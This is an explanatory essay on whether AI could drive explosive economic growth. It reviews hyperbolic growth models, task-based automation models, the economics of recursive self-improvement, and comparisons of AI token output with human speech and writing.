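The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero when t = 1/(abY0^b). Because the bracket is raised to a negative power, Y becomes infinite at that moment. An exponential curve also grows without limit, but it remains finite at every finite time.

Kremer's estimate of b for population, as Roodman reports it, was 1.22. For output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He also added random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention could shift everything that followed. In one of his simulated histories growth explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. He hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. However, starting from output in 2019, the model gave a median explosion date of 2047, plus or minus 16 years, and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output would never explode.

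These numbers depend on the equation being right. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by another Open Philanthropy researcher, notes that the same model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043. Economists in this debate use "explosive growth" to mean growth above about 30% a year, which is roughly ten times today's rate.

Roodman checked the model by fitting it to the data up to one date and simulating the period up to the next. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, and it has been surprisingly low since 1990. So the model misses both the suddenness of industrialisation and the recent slowdown, and Roodman accepts that the nineteenth century was probably a break from earlier growth.

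The slowdown makes the projected date much later. In the basic equation, the time left before infinity is 1 divided by the product of b and the current growth rate. For infinity to be 28 years away in 2019, the world economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year, but its growth had averaged about 3.7% since 2000.

Roodman takes the infinity in his equation as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge or crash. He does not believe that output will become infinite, which is physically impossible. Real inventions take time to spread, so growth happens in finite steps, and the equation leaves out natural resources. When he added resources that a growing economy uses up, output in the model took off and then collapsed. He calls his model the best statistical description of world economic history he has seen, though he jokes that this distinction is worth little.

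### How much of the record is guesswork

Both readings depend on figures for times when nobody measured output. Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. This method is reasonable because most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, but it means that for most of the record, a curve fitted to output is really fitted to population.

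The population figures are weak too. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for the book *What We Owe the Future*, compares six datasets and describes the approach behind all of them as "educated guess-work". Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled one of the most widely used datasets, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

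Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the most thorough critique of the single curve. He found very little evidence that growth was accelerating steadily before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological estimates of population, some based on the number of radiocarbon-dated finds, and thought the best data were slightly at odds with steady acceleration. A single change around the Industrial Revolution would fit at least as well.

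In the discussion under his post, Garfinkel reported fitting the equation to population data up to 1700. He estimated that b was between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean no acceleration, and stops just short of Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel put little weight on the result because the data were so poor.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in his reply that the estimates for AD 1 to 1500 were nearly useless for this purpose. He calculated that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply about 13,000-fold growth in the 10,000 years before AD 1. That is absurd, so growth must have sped up. But if the AD 1 figure is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth. The usual estimates imply roughly 50-fold, so the evidence for acceleration over that period mostly disappears.

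Christiano still preferred the single curve. In his view, the data after 1500 are the best available, and they show growth speeding up continuously over several centuries, which three separate exponentials fit badly. Hanson's model also has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would produce the same pattern after 1500. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also gave population a one-time boost in that period. He thought foraging, farming and industrial societies differed enough to grow in different ways, but he found the two accounts about equally plausible.

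Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, although any b above zero sends projected output to infinity. This is correct, but the range of Garfinkel's estimate also included zero. Roodman's stronger point was that, even if growth accelerates in episodes, an idea he was open to, Hanson's episodes lead to much the same outcome. If the next era doubles output in days, the one after that could arrive within days and double it in seconds.

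Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes a similar argument in *A note on historical economic growth*, though he admits there is no strong reason to expect the eras to follow a regular pattern. Without one, Hanson's method can't predict the speed or date of the next change in growth, and the record shows only that growth has changed greatly before. Coefficient Giving, summarizing a 2021 report on AI and growth, calls this an "ignorance perspective" and thinks it justifies assigning some probability to explosive growth. Christiano's conclusion from the historical record was "maybe, maybe not".

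### More people, more ideas

The case for another acceleration is stronger if we know what caused the earlier ones. Kremer and Roodman both rely on a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The loop works because ideas can be shared without being used up, so a million farmers can use the same improved plough design at once, even though each needs a separate plough.

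Roodman illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If labour, capital and skills all double, output doubles, as it would if someone built a second copy of the economy. If technology doubles as well, both copies become twice as productive, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy now adds 4 units of each input instead of 1, raising each from 2 to 6. The inputs have tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth keeps speeding up as long as the economy reinvests output in every input, including technology.

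For most of history, people who produced more food raised more surviving children. But as countries grew richer, people began to have fewer children, a change demographers call the demographic transition. In United Nations figures that Roodman cites, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Output growth has slowed less, partly because poorer countries such as China have been catching up.

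In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses this transition to explain why growth accelerated for 10,000 years and then levelled off in the richest countries. New ideas also seem to be getting harder to find, so steady progress requires a growing number of researchers. If population no longer responds to output, there is no reason to expect growth to keep accelerating. Commenters on a forum copy of Roodman's essay drew the natural conclusion that a model that fitted the past has stopped working, and pointed out that Kremer had adjusted his model to allow for the change.

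But Roodman finds this steadiness puzzling. American output per head has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If output growth depends on the number of people having ideas, it is not obvious why it stayed so steady. So he does not rule out that two centuries of steady growth are a pause in a longer acceleration.

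Machines that have ideas could restore the link between higher output and more ideas, which weakens when rich societies choose to have fewer children. These societies may well choose to build more computers, and a computer becomes useful in much less than the twenty years a child takes. More output would pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas, which would raise output again. This requires machines to replace researchers and not merely help them, and it could still fail if experiments, energy or some other scarce input limited growth.

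The strength of the loop would depend on how much useful research the machines do, which the labour measure comes closest to counting. The historical record has no examples of machines doing research on their own, so we can't infer from it whether or when AI will cause the next jump. Roodman calls AI the most plausible cause, but he bases that on what he thinks the technology could do, not on the 12,000 years of output estimates.

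## What economic models predict when machines can think

If people keep thinking as much as they do now and machines come to do 999 times as much, as Buhler forecasts, the world would have 1,000 times as much thinking as humans supply today. Output could grow by far less, depending mostly on how easily thinking can replace the other inputs to production, such as materials, buildings and manual labor.

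The elasticity of substitution measures how much firms shift from physical work to thinking when thinking becomes relatively cheaper. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work and firms respond by using 0.5% more thinking for each unit of physical work, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 2% more, it is 2. When the elasticity is below 1, firms spend a shrinking share of their money on thinking as it gets cheaper.

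Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, combine the two inputs with a standard formula:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is output, P is physical input, I is cognitive input, τ is the weight on physical input, and σ is the elasticity. In a simple example, the two inputs have equal weight, which is close to Buhler's split of the world economy, and both start at 1, so output is also 1. Cognitive input then rises to 1,000 while physical input stays at 1.

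- With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. P^ρ is still 1, I^ρ is 0.001, and their average is 0.5005. Raising that to the power −1 gives 1.998, so output only doubles.
- With an elasticity of 1, ρ is zero and 1/ρ has no value. But as ρ approaches zero, the formula approaches the square root of P × I, which is about 32.
- With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5. The square root of 1,000 is 31.6, its average with 1 is 16.3, and squaring that gives 266.

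| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking | Share of income paid for thinking (50% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 | 32% |
| 1 | 32 | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 266 | no limit | 97% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, nearly all the extra thinking adds little to output. Machines could do 99.9% of the world's thinking while all thinking, human and machine together, earned 0.1% of the world's income. But an elasticity below 1 can still allow a large effect. At 0.9, output is capped at 512 times today's level.

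The example also holds physical input fixed, an assumption that people who expect explosive growth mostly reject. If machine thinking led to twice as many factories and robots, output would roughly double again, even at an elasticity of 0.5.

### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines what would happen if machines could replace workers in most or all of the economy. Labour is the most important input that economies can't expand by reinvesting. A haulage firm can spend its profits on more trucks, but a country can't spend its income on more workers in the same way, because children take about twenty years to grow up and join the workforce. AI would remove that limit, and the paper bases three arguments on its removal.

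One argument is the old feedback loop between population and ideas, with machines in place of children. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate from American data, which already reflect ideas getting harder to find, that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If doubling all the machines and machine workers also doubles output, then doubling these and research effort together multiplies output by about 2.5, and growth speeds up. If land or energy ran short, twice the machines and workers might produce less than twice the output, but growth would still accelerate as long as they produced at least 60% more.

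Another argument predicts fast growth even without new ideas. At 2023 prices, and using a middling estimate of the brain's computing power, hardware to match one brain cost about $15,000. If software could use that hardware as well as a brain does, an economy that saved a fifth of its income could add machine workers and equipment fast enough to grow by 30% a year. This result is sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. An estimate ten times higher, still within the published range, raises the price to $150,000, and the economy would then have to save all its income to grow that fast. Erdil and Besiroglu expect falling hardware prices to close the gap, but they leave out the cost of robots.

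Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that automation could cause a huge one-off jump in output. If machines take over 90% of tasks at almost no cost and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. It rises tenfold because automation frees up resources for the remaining tasks, and tenfold again because output of the automated tasks becomes practically unlimited. Spread over a decade, that would be growth of 58% a year. But the calculation assumes unlimited machine labour, and they estimate that all the world's computing hardware at the time could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force.

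### What could block it

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge how likely each is to block explosive growth. They think regulation is "unlikely" to do so. Governments could restrict large training runs, ban AI from courtrooms and hospitals, or limit the data that developers use. But they would have to maintain these restrictions for decades, almost everywhere, while giving up an enormous economic and military advantage, and better software would keep making the technology cheaper to build. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a precedent from the Industrial Revolution. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but people smuggled both out from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament eventually gave up the bans.

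The comparison with England is weaker than it looks, because England wanted to keep its machines from foreigners who badly wanted them. It is easier for a country to restrict AI at home because its own voters dislike it, and the restrictions on nuclear power show that such limits can last. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI is more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power, because no government wants to be without it.

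They also call it "unlikely" that physical inputs will run short soon enough to prevent explosive growth. They estimate that sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as humanity uses, and that towns and cities cover about 1.5% of habitable land. That leaves room for output to grow about 100-fold even without more efficient use of resources. They say this would permit explosive growth if full automation took 20 years or less. But growing 100-fold in 20 years means growing 26% a year, slightly below their threshold of 30%, which would require a period of about 17 years. Factories would also have to be built fast enough. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so the world would have to grow twice as fast as China's peak rate to reach 30%.

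Erdil and Besiroglu reach the same verdict on slow automation, though they find this objection more compelling than most. If desk work is easy to automate and plumbing is very hard, a 10,000-fold increase in output might take 80 years, and growth would never reach 30%. They reply that even a very large gap in difficulty should take only 30 to 40 years to cross. And when tasks depend on each other, the last few to be automated are the most valuable, because they have been holding back all the rest. If machines took over 1% of tasks every year, growth would therefore be slow for decades and then extremely fast, provided that machines eventually reached the last few tasks.

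Erdil and Besiroglu think two of the other objections are each unlikely to block explosive growth: that AI systems will fail to do what their users intend, and that statisticians will fail to measure the growth. They rate the rest "very unlikely" to block it: research getting too hard, people preferring human services, the modest record of earlier technologies, and the laws of physics. Although each obstacle is unlikely, the nine still matter together. Overall, they judge explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century, and they consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low.

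### Weak links

The best-known argument for limits to growth is that a few slow tasks can hold back an economy no matter how fast the others become. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI in 2017. In their model, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow slowly, because growth depends on essential work whose productivity barely improves. The model also helps explain why growth has stayed steady and labour's share of income fairly stable through two centuries of automation. But it allows explosive growth if machines take over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

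Charles Jones has since tried to quantify the argument. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do, with an elasticity of substitution of only 0.3 between tasks. They call the tasks weak links because no amount of success at one makes up for failure at another.

They find that a firm gains nothing at the moment it replaces a worker with a machine, because it switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because the machine improves faster than the worker would have. In American business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened.

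Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly firms had automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". Their historical result depends heavily on its answers. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on the machines' yearly advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti use a simpler calculation for the future. If machines do a set of tasks infinitely well and those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Work that a person could do remotely with a computer might be a third of the economy. Automating all of it infinitely well would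 raise output by 19% at an elasticity of 0.3, though Jones and Tonetti give the figure as 18%.

Erdil and Besiroglu get a 100-fold increase in output from almost the same equation as Jones and Tonetti. They assume 90% of tasks are automated instead of a third, and they use a higher elasticity. They also let everyone whose work is automated move into the remaining tasks, while Jones and Tonetti's quick calculation leaves the output of those tasks unchanged. With a third of tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.3, letting everyone move would raise the gain from 19% to about 79%. That is probably too generous because retraining takes time, but it is odd to assume that nobody moves.

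Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas speed up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% and passes 6% by 2030. Incomes become infinite around 2060, but only if machines eventually take over every task.

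In the slower simulation, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do all tasks or leave 3% to people forever. After that, growth explodes if machines do all tasks and falls towards 0.5% a year if they don't. If the model is roughly right, we can't tell from decades of growth figures which of these futures we are in.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, because automation may arrive much earlier than they assume. The disagreement is about timing as much as theory, since both sides accept that the last weak links matter most.

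Jones calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). But in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that although computers invert matrices very quickly, people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks. Damage can come sooner, because breaking one part of a system can break the whole system. An AI system that is superhuman only at software could still help someone hack a bank or a virology laboratory.

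### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu, an AI expert and an economist, distinguish physical from cognitive work more carefully than Buhler does. They count work as "intelligence" only if it can be done remotely. Surgery, classroom teaching and arguing in court therefore belong to the physical sector, although they require plenty of thought. On this definition, machine thinking alone can take over a smaller part of the economy than the part in which people think for a living.

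In Kording and Marinescu's account, physical things such as arms and excavators change the world, and intelligence makes them more efficient. Once an excavator is digging as well as its engine and the soil allow, a cleverer driver adds nothing. A smarter controller can speed up a car factory and reduce scrap, but only up to the mechanical limits of the line. They also observe that nobody knows of a recipe that dramatically increases how much people enjoy food. They call this levelling-off intelligence saturation, and in their formula it occurs whenever the elasticity is below 1.

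They choose an elasticity below 1 by borrowing an estimate for capital and labour in manufacturing. Some guess like this is unavoidable, because nobody has observed an economy after a 1,000-fold increase in thinking. But capital and labour are different inputs from physical work and thinking, and estimates from small changes in wages or prices may not hold for very large ones.

Their supporting evidence is mixed. The psychologist Lewis Terman excluded two future Nobel laureates from his study of gifted children because their IQs were too low, and among the very highest earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises. This shows that small differences in ability between people matter less than one might expect, but it is a poor guide to what a billion extra researchers would do. The evidence that research yields less and less per researcher is more relevant, but falling yields don't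 imply a limit on progress, and Erdil and Besiroglu get explosive growth from the same estimates.

They also point out that information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth, although computing power was doubling every two years. Crafts's figure for the United States in the late 1990s was higher, but both numbers are tiny compared with the growth in computing. So far, large increases in machine computation have raised output only slightly.

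Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of a given AI task halves roughly every six months, while the price of industrial robots took thirty years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. They therefore expect AI to push workers out of desk jobs and into physical ones. In their main simulation, wages rise at first and then fall as displaced workers crowd into the physical sector. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off rather than falling. When thinking can easily replace physical work, AI increases total output more, but wages fall more steeply in the later stages of automation.

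### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, whose work with Acemoglu offers a reply to Leontief's comparison of workers with horses, examines what happens after AGI arrives and computing power keeps growing. He assumes that machines can do every task with some finite amount of computing. This includes physical tasks, because he counts the energy and the machinery that computers control as part of computing. Restrepo discloses that he sits on an advisory council of Anthropic, an AI company.

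Restrepo divides work into two kinds. **Bottleneck work** must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, moving goods, and doing science. The economy can keep growing without more **supplementary work**, such as hospitality, crafts, literature and perhaps academic economics. He called this accessory work in an earlier draft, *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025).

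Restrepo assumes that machines can do every task and proves that they eventually work on every bottleneck task, though people may work alongside them. If people alone did a bottleneck task, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold the economy back more each year until it became worth using computing power on it. In the long run, no scarce human task is left to limit growth, so the elasticity that dominates Jones and Tonetti's results stops mattering. Restrepo gives no date for this, and Jones and Tonetti leave open whether machines can do every task.

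If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, and H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, counting each worker at the most computing-intensive task they can do. A is the output from one unit of computing. People and computers now add to each other's output instead of multiplying it. If Q grows by 20% a year and is much larger than H, output also grows by about 20% a year.

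Workers whose jobs machines also do earn what it would cost to buy the computing power to replace them. An employer won't pay a translator $60,000 if $50,000 of computing does the same job, and can't hire one for $40,000 if rivals would offer more to avoid spending $50,000 on computing. Wages stay above zero because computing power is still scarce and each hour of human work frees some of it for other uses. People doing supplementary work that isn't automated earn less than their replacement cost. If they earned more, employers would save money by automating the work.

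Now suppose there are 100 workers who earned $50,000 each before AGI. It takes one unit of computing to replace each of them, and a unit produces $60,000 of output a year:

| Units of computing | Total output | Wage per worker | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $12 million | $60,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | $606 million | $60,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | $60 billion | $60,000 | 0.01% |

Every worker is $10,000 better off than before AGI, but labour's share of income still heads to zero because wages have stopped growing while computer owners' income keeps rising. A falling share therefore doesn't mean that workers are getting poorer, though they wouldn't share in further growth unless they also received some of the income from the machines. For the same reason, we can't infer much about how people live from a large machine share on the value measure.

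Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up below their level before AGI. Some workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, and in a competitive economy they would move if they were worth more there. So their pay in the economy with AGI must be at least as high as their old pay. This holds for workers as a group, but individual workers can lose badly.

The argument also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would still need land and energy, and if data centres drove up the prices of both, returning to the old way of life might cost more than it earned. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined income from labour and other scarce resources would rise in any case. But tenants could still be worse off if the gains went to landowners.

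How painful the transition is depends on whether computing power or software is scarcer. If software can already do a job but computing power is too expensive, machines take over each task gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and a new method makes a job automatable, the wage can drop at once, because the worker had been earning a premium for doing something no machine could. Wages could then fall much faster than handloom weavers' wages did.

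Restrepo then assumes that machines also do scientific research. Output grows faster than computing power, because some of the computing goes into finding better ways to use the rest. With Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the returns to research, output would grow about a third faster than computing power. Restrepo stresses that this does not produce a singularity, by which he means infinite output in finite time.

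Growth could still be explosive by the usual definition. On the figures he cites, the world's computing power grew 1,000-fold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. If computing still grew that fast once machines did all bottleneck work, his formula would give output growth of nearly 40% a year. His model avoids a singularity partly because he assumes that computing grows at a steady rate however clever the machines become. That assumption would fail if machines designed better chips or paid for more data centres.

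### When research speeds itself up

Good's intelligence explosion relied on an unstated assumption about how quickly improvements get harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues turn that assumption into a condition researchers can try to measure. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs.

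These models track algorithmic efficiency, which rises when better methods let developers train an equally capable AI system with less computation. On one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Higher efficiency usually makes the next improvement harder to find, but it also makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help with research.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the second effect by multiplying two elasticities: the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in efficiency, and the percentage rise in the pace of improvement from a 1% rise in capability. They then add the direct effect of efficiency on the pace of improvement. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If it is below 1, growth slows unless someone adds more researchers or computing.

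For example, suppose the direct effect is 0.4, and a 1% gain in efficiency makes systems 0.5% more capable. If 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.6%, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and the process dies out. If it speeds up research by 1.4% instead, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates. So AI can help a great deal with its own development without causing an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the condition for sustained acceleration using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score for each model. Each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, which write and test software largely on their own. Over ten points, research productivity would rise 2.4-fold at 9% per point, compared with 4-fold at 15%.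 They conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

The estimate is rough because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. It comes from *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calculation "very loose and meant to be a first draft", and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

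Even a strong feedback loop might weaken later. Researchers need computing to run experiments, so a thousand automated researchers with no spare chips could spend most of their time waiting. Training data could run out, or people might still have to choose which ideas to pursue. AI systems could also become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at anything else, in which case progress would speed up inside the laboratories with little effect on the rest of the economy.

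*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more dramatic result by including the wider economy. In its model, advances in one field of research help others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

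Basil Halperin co-wrote both papers, and they are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI helps research now, while Davidson and colleagues ask what would follow if software research needed no people. AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside their laboratories, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing, and what share of their technical advances AI systems produce.

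## Counting words and tokens

The volume measure is the easiest of the four to test because AI companies and governments publish token counts. Altman was already using it in February 2024. *ChatGPT creators OpenAI are generating 100 billion words per day, CEO says* (Griffin, 2024) quotes a Twitter post in which he wrote that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day, while all the people on Earth generated about 100 trillion, a thousand times as many.

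His figure for humans works out to 12,500 words a day for each of 8 billion people, close to what psychologists have measured for speech. His figure for machines was soon far out of date.

### How fast the counts have grown

Google has published a consistent series of monthly token totals over two years. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reports in *I/O 2026* that the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024, roughly 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The total grew nearly 50-fold in the first year and almost 7-fold in the second. The May 2026 figure is about 107 trillion tokens a day.

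Pichai also reports the traffic from outside developers, who reach Google's models through software interfaces. Pichai (2025) put this traffic at 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025. It was about 19 billion in May 2026, and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, gave about 22 billion for July. AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter* reports that it had reached 32 billion by the next quarterly call, in October. That is 46 trillion tokens a day, more than four times as many as a year earlier.

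In May, the developer traffic was about a quarter of Google's total. If it was still a quarter in October, Google was processing around 180 trillion tokens a day. Much of the remaining three quarters probably comes from Google's own products, such as the summaries its models write above search results, which about 2.5 billion people see each month.

China's totals are larger and harder to check. The National Data Administration, a government agency, counts "token calls", which seems to mean tokens processed. Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026) gives 100 billion a day at the start of 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and over 140 trillion by late March 2026. *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years* (Zhang, 2026) notes that no independent data was available to verify the agency's figures. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage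 tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports more than 500 trillion a day as of June, over three and a half times the March figure.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. Tang (2026), in *China's data production hits 52.26 zettabytes in 2025*, reports that daily use rose from just over 1 trillion to 100 trillion during 2025. The average for the year would have been about 21 trillion a day if use had grown by the same percentage every month, or about 50 trillion if it had grown in a straight line. But the official total of 21.1 quadrillion works out to 58 trillion a day. Either most of the growth came early in the year, which would be odd given that officials describe use as surging, or the agency counted the two figures differently.

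The 2026 figures are even less consistent. CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026), published in September, forecasts 100 quadrillion tokens for the whole year. At 500 trillion tokens a day, China would use 92 quadrillion in the second half alone. That leaves 8 quadrillion for the first half, or 44 trillion a day, less than half the official rate at the end of 2025. So either the forecast was already far too low when it was published, or the 500 trillion figure includes something that the other counts leave out.

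Less evidence is available for OpenAI. Altman's December 2025 figure of 10 trillion tokens a day was a supposition about an unnamed company. If he meant OpenAI, its output had grown about 75-fold in 22 months.

All of these sources benefit from reporting large numbers. Even if the Chinese figures are several times too high, the growth since early 2024 is enormous. It is harder to find a human total to compare with the machine total.

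### The thought-hour

David Gilmore proposed a unit for this comparison in 2024. His thought-hour is the amount of thinking a person does in an hour, which he set at 10,000 tokens. That is 125 words a minute, roughly the pace of unhurried speech. He then compared people with machines in these steps:

1. Knowledge workers, who are paid mainly to think, do about 1.9 trillion thought-hours a year. A billion people would reach that total if each thought for 1,900 hours.
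2. The hardware in his example writes 3,269 tokens a second. Converting this to an hourly rate and dividing by 10,000 gives the thought-hours that it produces in an hour.
3. Scaling this up to the world's AI hardware gives a yearly total for machines.

From this Gilmore forecast that machines would need about ten years to catch up. But in the second step he mistakenly converted 3,269 tokens a second to 196,140 an hour. That is the number per minute, and the hourly figure is 11.8 million. The hardware therefore produces about 1,177 thought-hours in an hour rather than the 20 or so he calculated, so his machine total was sixty times too small.

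With his other inputs unchanged, machines could already do about 5 trillion thought-hours a year, more than two and a half times as much as all knowledge workers. By that calculation, machines had already reached the level he expected in ten years.

The corrected machine total depends on whether 3,269 tokens a second is the speed of one chip or of a whole server. If it is the speed of one chip, the total remains 5 trillion. AI servers commonly hold eight chips, so if the figure is for a whole server but the scaling counts single chips, the total falls to about 0.6 trillion. That would have been a third of the knowledge workers' total, and at the growth rates of the past two years, machines would have taken months to match it.

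A bigger problem with both versions is that they count what the hardware could write if it did nothing else. Five trillion thought-hours a year is about 137 trillion tokens a day. In the first half of 2024, OpenAI was generating about 0.13 trillion tokens a day, Google was processing about 0.32 trillion, and China about 0.1 trillion. Other companies' output would add to that, but the three together come to about one 250th of Gilmore's corrected figure. Chips also train models, run slower models than the one in his example, and sit idle. His mistaken total, about 2.3 trillion tokens a day, happened to be much closer to what machines were actually writing.

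His estimate for people is still a useful benchmark. At 10,000 tokens per thought-hour, 1.9 trillion thought-hours a year is 52 trillion tokens a day. If everyone alive thinks at that rate for 16 waking hours, the total is about 1,300 trillion a day. This is 25 times the first figure only because it counts more people and more of their hours, including a nurse's thoughts on the bus home.

### How much people say and write

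Counting only the words people say or write avoids guessing about their thoughts. Thompson, an AI consultant, does this in his running tracker of machine output, and he has a better source for the human count than Altman's round numbers.

The research began as a test of the popular belief that women talk far more than men. In 2007 the psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues reported on 396 university students in the United States and Mexico, who wore recorders that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes. From these recordings the researchers estimated that women and men both spoke about 16,000 words a day. A 2024 replication with 2,197 participants, in 22 samples from several cultures, found lower averages of about 12,000 words for men and 13,300 for women.

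Thompson starts with 13,000 spoken words per person per day and adds 3,000 for typing and other writing, which brings the total back to 16,000. At 1.33 tokens a word, 8.3 billion people produce about 176 trillion tokens a day.

The 3,000 is a guess. The figure of 1.33 tokens a word is for English, and other languages often need more. Thompson also counts babies as if they talked as much as adults, though leaving out everyone under five would lower the total by only about 8%. These problems make little difference, and the human figure for speech and writing is probably right to within a factor of two, which makes it the most reliable number in the comparison.

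### Whether machines passed human speech in June 2026

In February 2026, Thompson projected that all AI models combined would overtake the 176 trillion by June, and that a single laboratory would by January 2027. He counts only generated tokens, as Altman said a fair comparison should.

The June date follows from two assumptions. Thompson estimates that Chinese laboratories generated about 29 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and that this was nearly half the world's total, which puts the daily world total at about 60 trillion. He then assumes that the total grows tenfold each year, so it passes 176 trillion in the middle of June. He describes the tenfold growth as stylised, and it is faster than Google's growth in the year to May 2026.

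Thompson's last update came in late May, just before the projected crossover, but we can apply his method to the later figures. Most companies report only tokens processed, and he assumes that a quarter of these are output. That gives 125 trillion output tokens from China's 500 trillion and about 27 trillion from Google's 107 trillion, or 152 trillion together. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and everyone else would have needed to supply the other 24 trillion, which seems likely, since Altman was already supposing 10 trillion for one company six months earlier.

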